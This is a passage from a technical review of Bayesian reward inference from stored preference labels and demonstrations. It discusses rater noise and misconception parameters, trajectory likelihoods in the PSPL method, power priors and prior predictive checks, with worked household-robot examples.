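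A wrong β matters less when labels are plentiful and θ can take any value. Because only the product βθ affects the answers, a learner that assumes β = 5 when the truth is 1 will learn weights about a fifth of their true size. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Overestimating β is therefore most harmful when there are few labels, unlike overestimating λ, which is most harmful when there are many.

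### Estimating competence from the data

Maximum likelihood is the obvious way to estimate β, and most of the work on it concerns demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives each demonstrator an expertise level from 0 (acts at random) to 1 (follows the best policy), which can vary from state to state. It fits the policy and the expertise levels together, from demonstrations labelled only by who produced them. The idea comes from work on crowdsourced labels, where Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 a way to estimate each annotator's error rate.

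The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, but the fit is not always unique. Suppose a demonstrator chooses the first of two actions 70% of the time. The best policy might also choose it 70% of the time, or it might choose it 90% of the time while the demonstrator has an expertise of one half. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy can be recovered if the learner knows which skills each state requires and these skills overlap enough between states. More demonstrators make the ambiguity less likely. Their model has no equivalent of λ, because every demonstrator is a noisy copy of the best policy.

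Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, added the missing error εᵢ in each demonstrator's idea of the reward. Demonstrator i acts on the reward parameter θ + εᵢ with precision βᵢ. This is the same two-part model as PSPL's, but estimated separately for each person. They tested it on a grid with five simulated demonstrators whose errors were independent. Across the settings they tried, its policies earned on average 30.3% more reward than those from a standard method that treats all the demonstrators as one expert. The advantage was greatest for demonstrators who were precise but mistaken about the reward.

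But maximum likelihood alone cannot separate θ from the errors. A shared θ of zero fits just as well if each εᵢ accounts for that person's whole reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani discouraged this by penalizing large errors. In a linear model, such a penalty has the same form as PSPL's (λ²/2)‖θ − ϑ‖², so choosing its strength amounts to choosing λ. Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that their method recovers a better reward than standard inverse reinforcement learning, and outside the grid they judged it by the policies it produced.

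Hao and colleagues propose two ways to estimate β for bandits. The first fits a reward parameter to the rewards recorded in the demonstrations, then picks the β that makes the expert's choices most probable. A preference dataset has no recorded rewards, so the learner must estimate both β and ϑ from the labels. Doubling β and halving ϑ leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so only the prior on the size of ϑ can make one pair of values more plausible than the other.

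The second method is an entropy rule, β ≈ c/H, where H is the entropy of the actions in the dataset, a measure of how evenly they are spread. An expert who chooses carefully will repeat a few good actions, which lowers H and raises the estimate of β. Agnihotri and colleagues recommend the same rule for PSPL, but it suits preferences poorly. The household dataset contains the same four trajectories whether the owner labels them carefully or by tossing a coin, so H is the same in both cases. Agnihotri and colleagues justify the rule using net counts, the number of times an action appears in preferred trajectories minus the number in rejected ones. These counts depend on the labels, but they can be negative, so they must be turned into a distribution before their entropy can be computed. The constant c is also a free choice.

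In Hao and colleagues' simulations, both methods did worse than using the true β but much better than ignoring the demonstrations. Maximum likelihood performed poorly when β was large, because a very deliberate expert tries few options and leaves little data about the rest. They also gave the algorithm values of β from 1 to 20 when the true value was 10. Its performance fell as the error grew, but it still beat the two simpler methods. Agnihotri and colleagues report similar robustness for PSPL.

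### Why λ needs outside evidence

Hao and colleagues describe λ as "not quite 'estimable'" from one expert in one environment. Even a learner that knew both θ and ϑ would have only one draw of the error. With a single feature, the natural estimate of λ² is 1/(ϑ − θ)², which has an infinite mean because the error can easily be close to zero by chance. Several features provide several draws if their errors are independent and equally large on average. In practice, the learner does not know θ, so it cannot measure any of these errors.

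Asking the rater to judge some pairs twice can help, because the rate of agreement is evidence about β. On a pair with a gap of 1 in the rater's own view, two independent answers agree 61% of the time when β = 1 and 99% when β = 5. The repeats should be far enough apart that the rater does not remember the first answer. Repeats provide no evidence about λ, because a mistaken rater will make the same mistake both times.

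Gold-standard pairs, whose correct answers are already known, can expose a rater's misconception. If the rater gets the same pair wrong almost every time, the cause is probably a wrong ϑ, while a mix of right and wrong answers suggests a low β. Knox and colleagues used a simple version of this check when they excluded people who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. Such questions are often easy, so they catch only large misconceptions. A harder test would have the rater label pairs from tasks with known rewards, although the rater's λ may differ between tasks.

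Using M raters with independent errors of the same size lowers the limiting variance from 1/(1 + λ²) to 1/(1 + Mλ²). With λ = 2, five raters reduce it from 0.2 to 0.048. Their disagreement can also be used to estimate λ, because the difference between two raters' estimates has variance 2/λ² in each direction. But if confusing instructions mislead all the raters in the same way, their agreement will make λ look too high.

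The loss function extends easily to several raters by giving each one its own ϑ, label terms and penalty for distance from θ. Agnihotri and colleagues describe this as repeating all three parts of their loss for each rater, but the third part includes the starting prior, which should enter only once.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

Even careful estimates of β and λ will leave some error in the model of the rater, and in theory a small error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies learners that choose the single reward parameter that best explains a person's actions. It proves that, for any continuous-action problem, dataset and assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence but whose true reward is far from the inferred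 one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two reward parameters.

The proof depends on an unlikely person, whose behaviour differs from the model at precisely the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues then ruled out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c in every direction. Under this assumption,

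expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

so better models of people guarantee a tighter bound on the error. A single comparison does not meet the condition, because its likelihood is flat in any direction at right angles to x. A dataset whose feature differences cover every direction has curvature on average, which may be enough for a similar bound, but the theorem does not establish this.

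Their experiments supported the more optimistic result. In grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the role of chance or cared too much about immediate rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model. Hong and colleagues then had ten people play a spacecraft landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. The inferred reward improved as the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into a model of near-perfect play. That is encouraging, but blending moves a model more directly towards real behaviour than most corrections would, so a researcher who fixes one bias at a time may see less regular progress.

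Other studies found that the default assumptions can make reward inference much less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that assumed noisy rationality and β = 10. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away to notice. A learner that assumes foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be about as good as the larger one.

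*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) is more relevant to stored preferences because it covers comparisons as well as demonstrations. It reports that overestimating the rationality coefficient, which plays the role of β, can have "dire effects" on the inferred reward. Fitting the coefficient to real answers helped even when people had systematic biases that the model did not include. When people acted very badly, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at the same β. This is a good reason to estimate β separately for each source of data.

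The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a flashy package because they cannot properly assess a cheaper one. A robot watching the shopper concludes that they value flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. The same error can occur with a preference dataset, even though it records both options, if the rater saw only part of a trajectory and the learner computes x from all of it.

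### Discounting old labels

Statisticians have a simpler remedy for old data of doubtful relevance, the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. It raises the old likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

ν₁(θ) ∝ Pr(D₀ | θ)^a · ν₀(θ)

The old data count fully at a = 1 and not at all at a = 0. In the running example, a = 0.5 lowers the probability of C from 0.53 to 0.43. The power prior is particularly good at correcting for duplicates. For the owner who gave each answer five times from memory, a = 1/5 restores exactly 0.53. Unlike lowering β, lowering a does not move the peak of the likelihood.

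A fixed a cannot represent a mistaken rater, because with enough labels the posterior will still shrink to a point. To match the two-part model, a has to fall as the dataset grows. In the rough one-direction calculation above, the matching value is

a = 1 / (1 + N / (4λ²))

With λ = 2, this is 0.14 for 100 labels and 0.016 for 1,000. A dataset with many comparisons in one direction and few in another would need a different a for each, because the rater's misconception dominates only where there are many labels. A single power discounts both directions equally, but the two-part model adjusts each separately.

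The power prior doesn't require a theory of the rater, so it is still useful when nobody knows why the old labels might be misleading. But the old data cannot determine a, just as they cannot determine λ. If the learner can get new labels from the owner, it can compare several values of a and keep the one whose informed prior best predicts those labels.

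## When the expert's policy adds evidence about the reward

Up to this point, the stored trajectories have only been things for the rater to compare. But someone or something produced them, and if that was an expert, the expert's actions are evidence about the reward too. In PSPL, Agnihotri and colleagues include this evidence in their formula for the informed prior:

ν₁(θ) ∝ ν₀(θ) · ∏ₙ Pr(Yₙ | τₙ, τ′ₙ, θ) · Pr(τₙ | θ) · Pr(τ′ₙ | θ)

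Here τₙ and τ′ₙ are the two trajectories in pair n, and Yₙ is the label. The formula multiplies the starting prior ν₀ by the preference likelihood of each label and by a trajectory likelihood for each trajectory. Agnihotri and colleagues say the trajectory likelihood "incorporates information about the expert's policy" and so makes the prior more informative, but whether it does depends on how the trajectories got into the dataset.

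A trajectory can be used both as evidence in itself and as half of a comparison without double counting, because the probability of a labelled pair is the probability of the pair times the probability of the label given the pair. Splitting the pair's probability into one factor per trajectory, however, assumes that the trajectories are independent given θ. Agnihotri and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to RLHF, where two answers are independent once the prompt is fixed. The assumption fails if someone deliberately matches good trajectories with bad ones.

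### Only the actions can depend on θ

The trajectory likelihood is a product of start, action and transition probabilities:

Pr(τ | θ) = ρ(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁, θ) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂, θ) · … · π(a_H | s_H, θ)

ρ gives the probability of the start state, P gives the transition probabilities, and π is the behaviour policy. Neither ρ nor P depends on θ. For example, a watering can is equally likely to spill whether or not its owner cares about plants. ρ and P therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving only the action probabilities. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove this as a lemma for demonstrations. The transitions still inform PSPL's separate belief about the environment.

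The product also assumes that nobody filtered the trajectories. If a curator keeps only successful episodes, the dataset contains information about the reward even when a random policy produced them. The likelihood then needs another factor for the probability that the curator keeps each trajectory.

### Trajectories that ignore the reward

If the behaviour policy is a random number generator, a scripted tour of the house or a controller built for another job, its action probabilities are the same for every θ. The trajectory likelihood is then constant in θ and cancels when the informed prior is normalised, so that prior depends only on the starting prior and the labels.

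The trajectories determine which comparisons the rater can make. If none of them includes watering a plant, the labels can't provide information about the reward for watering plants. But a trajectory's presence in the dataset is not evidence for or against any θ.

### Trajectories from an expert

If an expert produced the trajectories, the product of the action probabilities is called the demonstration likelihood. The usual version assumes that the expert chooses actions by a softmax, a rule that gives better options exponentially higher probability. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

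π(a | s, θ) = exp(c Q_θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q_θ(s, b))

where Q_θ(s, a) is the best total reward the expert can expect under θ after taking action a in state s. The sum runs over every action b that was available. The constant c does for actions what β does for labels.

In the running example, suppose an expert chose each of the four stored trajectories from the same four options, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their rewards. Each choice is a single decision, so the reward of a trajectory takes the place of Q. With c = 1, the probabilities are:

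| Trajectory | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.610 | 0.083 | 0.366 |
| Second | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0.134 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.610 | 0.366 |
| Fourth | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.134 |
| All four (product) | 0.00093 | 0.00093 | 0.00242 |

The four choices together are about 2.6 times as probable under C as under A or B. An expert who cared only about rooms would rarely choose the second or third trajectory, which clean no rooms. The two labels had already raised the probability of C to 0.53, and the expert's choices raise it to 0.74. If the expert were more deliberate, with c = 2, that probability would be 0.97.

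The denominator of the softmax is essential because it compares the chosen action with the alternatives, so a reward does not become more probable just by giving every action a high value. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticise Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method on a related point. In their statement of its posterior, the exponential of the summed action values is divided only by a constant that is the same for every reward. They call this choice "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Leaving out the denominators in the running example would raise the probability of C to 0.96, simply because C adds up more kinds of reward.

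Real experts usually choose one action at a time, and a product of softmaxes over actions is not generally a softmax over whole trajectories. The two do agree under one common model. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises reward plus entropy, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The value of a state, V(s), is then ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a), and the probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Now take an episode of fixed length with predictable transitions and no discounting of later rewards. Each Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the V of the next state, so in the product over steps every V cancels except the one at the start:

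Pr(actions | s₁, θ) = exp(r_θ(τ)) / exp(V(s₁))

This is a softmax over all trajectories that begin in s₁. If outcomes depend on chance, the cancellation fails, and a softmax over whole trajectories would attribute lucky outcomes to the expert's choices.

### Random trajectories mistaken for an expert's

If a random number generator produced the four trajectories, the rise from 0.53 to 0.74 is unwarranted. Under uniform random choice, these four have probability 1/256, or 0.0039, which is higher than under any of the three expert models. The trajectories appear equally often because nobody was choosing between them, but the learner infers that the expert values both rooms and plants.

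More data can make this error worse. Suppose the owner cares only about clean rooms, so A is correct, and the dataset contains ten copies of each pair, with a fresh label for each copy. With β = 1, the labels alone will typically favour A over C by about 200 to 1, but the likelihood of the forty random trajectories favours C over A by about 13,000 to 1. A learner that uses both will favour C by about 67 to 1. Each additional copy of the two pairs adds, on average, more false evidence for C than its labels add for A, so more labelled copies will never correct the mistake.

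The opposite error, leaving out the trajectory likelihood when an expert did produce the trajectories, is milder. The learner loses information, but the preference likelihood is still correct given the trajectories. With enough varied labels from a rater who knows θ, the posterior will still concentrate on the true θ. Leaving out the trajectory likelihood is therefore the safer default when the source of the trajectories is in doubt.

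### Unknown and mixed sources

A learner that wants to use trajectories of uncertain origin has to model the uncertainty. The simplest way is to assign a probability to each possible source and average:

Pr(trajectories | θ) = w · Pr(trajectories | expert, θ) + (1 − w) · Pr(trajectories | random)

In the running example, suppose that all four trajectories came from the same source, which was equally likely to be an expert or a random number generator. After seeing the trajectories and labels, the learner assigns a probability of 0.31 to the source being an expert. The probability of C is then 0.60, much closer to the 0.53 from the labels alone. If the file mixes sources, the learner must average over the possible sources separately for each trajectory, and a record of each trajectory's source would be more useful than any of this modelling.

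Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis offer a more general solution. They put a prior on rewards and then, for each reward, a prior on the policies that an agent with that reward might follow. The posterior averages over those policies:

Pr(θ | demonstrations) ∝ Pr(θ) · ∫ π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(a_T | s_T) · Pr(π | θ) dπ

In the experiments, every policy is a softmax in optimal action values, and the only uncertainty about it is the value of c. The experiments use a gamma prior on c that reduces to the exponential distribution with mean 1. With this prior, the probability of C in the running example is 0.61. The learner thinks c is probably small because the expert seems to have chosen the four trajectories so evenly.

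They tested the method on randomly generated decision problems and on mazes where each move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random adjacent state. The learner watched a softmax demonstrator, inferred the reward and planned its own policy. Over 100 runs, the policies from their basic model consistently outperformed the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. This is possible because some of the demonstrator's actions are treated as noise in the model, so the learner doesn't copy them. Their versions of Ng and Russell's method and Ramachandran and Amir's method did not improve on the demonstrator on average. The simulated demonstrator came from exactly the family of policies assumed in the model, so the results don't show how well the method works with other kinds of expert.

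Language models are hard to fit into any such model of the expert. A language model trained on human writing imitates people who were pursuing their own goals, so its answers probably reflect some widely shared tastes, but this does not make it a softmax expert for a particular rater's θ. If developers have tuned it on that rater's judgements, its answers depend on θ through those judgements, and the correct treatment depends on whether the learner also has the judgements.

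### Trajectories that the learner chose

During PSPL's online phase, the learner produces its own trajectories by drawing θ from its current belief and following a policy that would be optimal for the draw. Its later trajectories will tend to score well under the true θ, so it may seem that they should count as demonstrations. They should not. Once we know the earlier data, the learner's choice depends only on those data and a random draw:

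Pr(aₖ | sₖ, earlier data, θ) = Pr(aₖ | sₖ, earlier data)

The right-hand side does not contain θ, so it cancels. Any resemblance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's comes from labels the learner has already used. Adding a demonstration likelihood would count those labels again and treat the learner's own guesses as evidence that they were correct.

Agnihotri and colleagues state this condition explicitly in the bandit version. PSPL's loss function is consistent with the condition because it includes the label and transitions for each online pair but no action probabilities.

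In the active learning method of Brown and colleagues, the robot samples rewards from its current posterior, finds the state where its best-guess policy risks losing the most reward, and asks a person which action to take there. The person's answer adds a softmax factor to the likelihood because the person knows something that the robot does not, while the robot's choice of state adds no factor. In another version, the robot performs a trajectory and the person marks the good and bad parts, and only the marks are evidence about the reward.

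The argument requires the learner to have all the data that guided the choice of trajectories. Suppose an earlier project chose its trajectories using 5,000 labels, but only the last 1,000 survive. The trajectories then carry some information from the 4,000 missing labels. A learner could in principle recover part of it by modelling the earlier project's algorithm, but finding the missing labels would be far better.

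### The term that PSPL's experiments leave out

Agnihotri and colleagues say that the trajectory likelihood makes the informed prior more informative, but their practical algorithm does not use it. The algorithm minimises a loss function, which they derive in an appendix by taking the logarithm of the posterior. For the stored data, this gives the log preference likelihood plus the log trajectory likelihood. In the next line, they replace the trajectory term with "constant" without explaining why.

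If the trajectory likelihood is constant in θ, the behaviour policy does not depend on the reward. This contradicts the claim that the expert's policy adds evidence about the reward, but it is consistent with Agnihotri and colleagues' remark, made about the formula for transitions, that they make no assumptions about the behaviour policy. Without such an assumption, we cannot calculate the trajectory likelihood as a function of θ.

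The replacement also removes the stored transition probabilities, which depend on the unknown environment and so are not constant. According to the main text, the algorithm updates its transition counts from all trajectories, so this may be a mistake in the derivation that did not affect the code.

All of PSPL's reported experiments use the practical algorithm, so any benefit from stored data must come from the labels and, if the code follows the main text, from the transitions, rather than from an expert's action probabilities. One robustness test is titled "Different Preference Generation Expert Policy", but it changes how the simulated rater labels the pairs, not how the learner treats the trajectories. The main theorem relies on the rater's error rate and on how often actions appear in preferred and rejected trajectories. It doesn't model how an expert chooses actions, so it doesn't test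 whether the expert's policy adds evidence about the reward either.

The bandit paper has the same inconsistency in a different form. Its formula for the informed prior writes the probabilities of the two stored actions without θ, but the text below it says that these actions carry information about the environment through a probability that depends on θ. The problem statement assumes that a fixed distribution μ generates the actions, so the appendix marks their probability as independent of θ and drops it. In the experiments, μ is uniform. For data generated this way, dropping the term is correct and the sentence about the expert's policy is wrong.

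The sentence may be left over from the work on demonstrations by Hao and colleagues, where the stored actions really did come from an expert. Treating them as evidence greatly reduced regret there, so the missing term could be valuable in PSPL too. For expert trajectories, the loss would gain a term for every stored action:

−[c Q(s, a) − ln Σ_b exp(c Q(s, b))]

The learner would then have to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward to obtain Q. To find out whether the term is worth the extra work, researchers could run PSPL with and without it on two datasets, one of expert trajectories and one of random trajectories. The term should help on the expert dataset, and researchers could measure how much it hurts on the random one.

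### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Other researchers have combined the two kinds of evidence explicitly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a framework that covers both. They treat each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where every option corresponds to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. In the simplest case, the person chooses trajectory τ from the set S with probability

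Pr(τ | S, θ) = exp(β r_θ(τ)) / Σ_{τ′ in S} exp(β r_θ(τ′))

If S contains two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If S contains every trajectory the person could have produced, it is a demonstration likelihood. In the running example, each label is a choice from two trajectories and each of the expert's decisions is a choice from four. The learner multiplies the probabilities of all these choices.

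In this framework, a random trajectory isn't evidence about the reward because nobody chose it. The learner must also state what the alternatives were. If the expert could not reach the plants, the second and third trajectories should not be in S, and choosing the first is not evidence about whether plants matter. Jeon and colleagues also point out that a person's choice of feedback type can itself be informative. Someone who grabs a robot's arm when they could have waited to answer a question probably thinks the robot's current behaviour has low reward.

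A demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison. A two-way comparison provides at most one bit, and a choice among four trajectories provides at most two. A demonstration with 20 steps and four actions per step could provide up to 40 bits, although a noisy expert will provide far fewer. This supports Palan and colleagues' decision to start with demonstrations.

In simulations by Palan and colleagues, a method that combined a prior from demonstrations with comparison questions learned the reward with fewer questions than a standard method that used comparisons alone. In a user study, participants rated the robot trained with the combined method as better at learning what they wanted than one trained by standard inverse reinforcement learning, and they preferred to use the combined system. The method also used the demonstrations to help generate the comparison questions, so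 the prior may not account for the whole improvement.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* develops the same two-stage approach, with questions chosen to be informative for the robot and easy for the person to answer. If the demonstrations and labels are already fixed, the order in which the learner uses them doesn't change the posterior, because the likelihoods are multiplied together. If the learner can still choose its questions, demonstrations should come first so that it can avoid asking about what they have already settled. A learner with only an offline preference dataset doesn't get this benefit until it collects new labels.

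Multiplying the likelihoods also requires the errors in the two sources to be independent given θ, which fails if the same person provided both the labels and the demonstrations with the same mistaken idea of the reward. Some datasets pair a demonstration with a random trajectory and automatically label the demonstration as preferred. This label adds no information beyond the demonstration itself, so including both a preference likelihood and a demonstration likelihood would count the expert's choice twice.

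Calculating the posterior from each source separately is a useful check before combining them. In the running example, the labels alone give C a probability of 0.53 and the expert's choices alone give it 0.56, so the two sources agree. If one source strongly favoured A and the other strongly favoured B, their product could give C a high probability even though neither source supported it strongly. Such a conflict is a reason to question the models of the rater and the expert, or to ask whether the person wants the robot to act as they do.

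### What the expert believed about the environment

An expert's actions depend on both the reward and what the expert thinks will happen. Someone who never waters the plants may not care about them, or may believe that the tap is broken. A demonstration likelihood that uses the true transition probabilities will attribute the behaviour to the reward in both cases.

Wei and colleagues therefore infer the expert's reward and the expert's internal model of the environment together. The true transition probabilities still cancel from the likelihood, for the reason given earlier, but the expert's beliefs about them remain because they affect the action probabilities. If the expert's model could be anything, the learner could not distinguish a high reward from false optimism about the consequences of an action. Wei and colleagues reduce this ambiguity with a prior that favours internal models that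 predict the observed transitions well:

ln Pr(θ, expert's model) = m · Σ ln P̂(s′ | s, a) + constant

P̂ is the expert's supposed model, and the sum covers the transitions in the demonstrations. The weight m represents how accurate we think the expert's model is. (Wei and colleagues call it λ, but PSPL's λ concerns knowledge of the reward rather than of the environment.) At m = 0, the observed transitions place no restriction on what the expert believed. At m = 1, the formula has the same effect as assuming that the observed transitions came from the expert's own model. The formula is built from the demonstrations, so it is not strictly a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the data.

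A large m has the added benefit of teaching the learner to avoid relying on situations that the expert never visited. The learner fits a reward and a model so that the expert's recorded behaviour scores well compared with the learner's own plans. The prior forces the model to match the data where there are any. Elsewhere, the learner can improve the fit with a model that predicts bad outcomes for its own plans. Earlier methods often needed a specially designed penalty to get the same caution. Wei and colleagues report that, in simulated robot control tasks, their algorithms outperformed the best existing methods for learning from stored demonstrations.

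Wei and colleagues prove a bound on the difference in performance between the learner and the expert, which suggests that accuracy about the environment matters a great deal over long tasks. The bound contains the error in imitating the expert's actions, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), and the square root of the error in the transition model, multiplied by a factor that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound is a worst case, and real losses may be far smaller.

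The main consequence for an informed prior is that beliefs about the reward and the environment become linked. PSPL updates them separately from stored data, which is valid as long as the trajectory likelihood doesn't include the expert's policy. Once it does, each recorded action is evidence about both θ and the expert's model, so the learner needs a joint distribution over them. Wei and colleagues calculate only the most probable combination, though they say that approximating the full posterior is feasible. They also use only demonstrations. Comparisons could help resolve the remaining ambiguity, because a rater who sees two completed trajectories can judge the results without predicting them. If the owner prefers a trajectory in which the robot waters the plants, the broken tap was probably the reason for neglecting them.

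## Choosing the starting prior and seeing what it does

So far, the running example has given A, B and C a starting probability of one third each. If the learner instead expects most owners to care about only one thing, it might start C at 0.1 and A and B at 0.45 each. The two labels favour C as strongly as before, but C's probability now rises only to 0.20, instead of 0.53. If the owner gave the same two answers twice more, with fresh attention each time, C would reach 0.56. With the sceptical prior, the learner therefore needs about four extra labels to become as confident in C as it was with equal starting probabilities.

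In practice θ can take infinitely many values, which makes it harder to see what a prior assumes. Some of those assumptions matter less as labels accumulate, but others remain in the informed prior however many labels we collect.

### Families of prior

A uniform prior gives every θ within some range the same density. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest it when the learner has no information about the reward except its range. The range is a strong assumption, because if the prior stops at 1 and the true weight is 1.5, no number of labels will move the posterior past 1. With many features, a uniform prior can also strongly favor long weight vectors. With ten features, a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length at most one puts 99.9% of its probability on vectors longer than one half.

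Oh and Iyengar suggest a normal or Laplace prior when rewards should be close to particular values. The normal prior is the usual choice, and PSPL uses it. It rules out no θ, gives a posterior with a single peak under Bradley-Terry, and can express correlations between weights. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails, which suits problems where most features are irrelevant and a few matter a lot.

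The difference shows up with few labels. For a single weight with a prior variance of 1, β = 1 and a feature difference of 1, one label moves the peak of the posterior to 0.40 under the normal prior. Under the Laplace prior, the peak stays at exactly zero after two labels that agree and reaches only 0.11 after a third. The rest of the distribution still shifts with the first label, so a learner that keeps the whole posterior doesn't get weights of exactly zero.

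A Beta prior suits a reward that must lie between two limits. If both of its parameters are below one, its density is highest near those limits, which fits a task where most states are worth almost nothing and a few are worth a great deal. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) lists uniform, normal and Beta priors as Ramachandran and Amir's suggestions, but uses only the uniform prior and leaves comparing them to future work. Switching to a non-Bayesian method usually doesn't avoid the need for a prior, because most such methods of inverse reinforcement learning amount to finding the most probable reward under some prior, as Oh and Iyengar point out.

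Statisticians who use Bradley-Terry to rank teams or chess players face a slightly different problem, because each item has its own strength and there are no features. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, set out four requirements for a prior in this setting:

- Swapping two teams should make no difference.
- Swapping winning and losing should make no difference.
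- The probabilities should add up to one.
- Removing a team that has played no games should leave beliefs about the others unchanged.

A flat prior on the log-strengths fails the third requirement. Independent normal priors on the log-strengths meet all four requirements, as does a symmetric generalisation of the logistic distribution.

The fourth requirement is the most useful for stored trajectories. One natural extension of a uniform prior to several items multiplies a factor for every pair. Adding a third trajectory then narrows the prior on the gap between the first two, even if nobody compares the third with anything, so the prior on a pair depends on how many other trajectories are in the file. A prior on θ avoids this problem because the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of trajectories. Whelan's first requirement is less relevant. A league table has to treat all teams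 alike to be fair, but a household robot's prior can reasonably favor rewards that penalize breaking things.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) instead gives each strength an independent gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. The probability of preferring one item to another then has a Beta(a, a) prior, which is uniform from 0 to 1 when a = 1. The rate b does not affect this prior, because multiplying all the strengths by the same number changes no preference probability. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Caron and Doucet's programs set b to aK − 1 by default, where K is the number of items, so that the prior on the total strength peaks at one.

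Domain knowledge can set the mean and correlations of a normal prior. Suppose the robot has a third feature, the number of vases it breaks. A normal prior with mean −2 and variance 1 for this feature's weight gives a 2.3% probability that the owner likes broken vases, while a prior with mean zero gives 50%. Correlations let the learner generalise, so if owners who care about plants also tend to care about the garden, learning about one weight will shift its estimate of the other. A prior with correlations improved results in Ramachandran and Amir's adventure game.

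Data from earlier tasks can supply the same information. If a company has estimated the plant weights of 100 households, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, it knows the average weight to within about 0.05. The prior for the next household should still have a standard deviation of about 0.5, because the new owner may differ from the average as much as previous owners did. With pooled data, it is easy to use the 0.05 by mistake. Estimation error also inflates the spread of the 100 estimates, so a careful analyst would subtract the variance of that error first. In 2023, Hejna and Sadigh took a less explicit approach by applying meta-learning to preferences. Meta-learning trains a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples.

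### The prior's scale and the rater's deliberateness

Because the labels depend only on the product of β and θ, a normal prior with standard deviation 10 and β = 1 makes the same predictions as one with standard deviation 1 and β = 10. The prior's scale therefore acts as a temperature. An analyst with a wide prior expects decisive answers and draws strong conclusions from each one, while an analyst with a narrow prior expects noise. If the rater may be mistaken, λ matters too, and doubling the prior's standard deviation leaves the predicted labels unchanged if the analyst also halves both β and λ.

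*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows et al., 2024) describes the same effect for demonstrations. If we assume the expert is almost deterministic, tiny differences in reward are enough to explain its choices, so the inferred rewards bunch together. Only large differences can explain why a very noisy expert would choose well.

One remedy is to fix the length of θ so that β alone determines how decisive the answers are. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to one. They need a fixed scale because they bound the reward a policy might lose, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant could make that loss any size without changing the best policy. Other work places θ on the unit sphere, where the squares of the weights add up to one. Both rules exclude a reward of zero everywhere, so they cannot represent an owner who doesn't care.

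The choice between these rules affects how well a candidate explains the labels, because it sets how strongly someone with two interests is assumed to feel about each. In the running example, A and B already satisfy both rules, but C = (1, 1) shrinks to (0.5, 0.5) under Brown and Niekum's rule and to (0.71, 0.71) on the sphere. The smaller gaps make C a worse explanation of the labels, so its final probability falls from 0.53 to 0.45 and 0.49, respectively.

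### The prior predictive check

The easiest way to see what a prior's scale implies is to simulate answers from it before looking at any labels. The learner draws many values of θ from ν₀, computes the probability of each preference for the stored pairs, and checks how close those probabilities are to 0 or 1. Statisticians call the resulting distribution over answers the prior predictive distribution. Whelan uses it to compare priors, since two priors that assign different probabilities to the same set of results cannot be equivalent.

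A standard normal prior looks harmless, but the features of a trajectory are sums over all its steps, so feature differences can be large. Suppose they have length 20. With β = 1, the reward gap θ·x then has a standard deviation of 20, and about 88% of the prior's probability lies on values of θ for which the rater is more than 95% certain. The learner has assumed an almost infallible rater without meaning to. Narrower priors give very different predictions:

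| Standard deviation of each weight | Probability that the choice is over 95% certain | Probability that a second answer repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.59 |

The last column is useful because people often have a rough idea of what its value should be. If raters give the same answer about 70% of the time when they judge a typical pair twice, a standard deviation of 0.1 is reasonable and the standard normal prior is far too wide. A standard deviation of about 0.085 would make all preference probabilities from 0 to 1 roughly equally likely.

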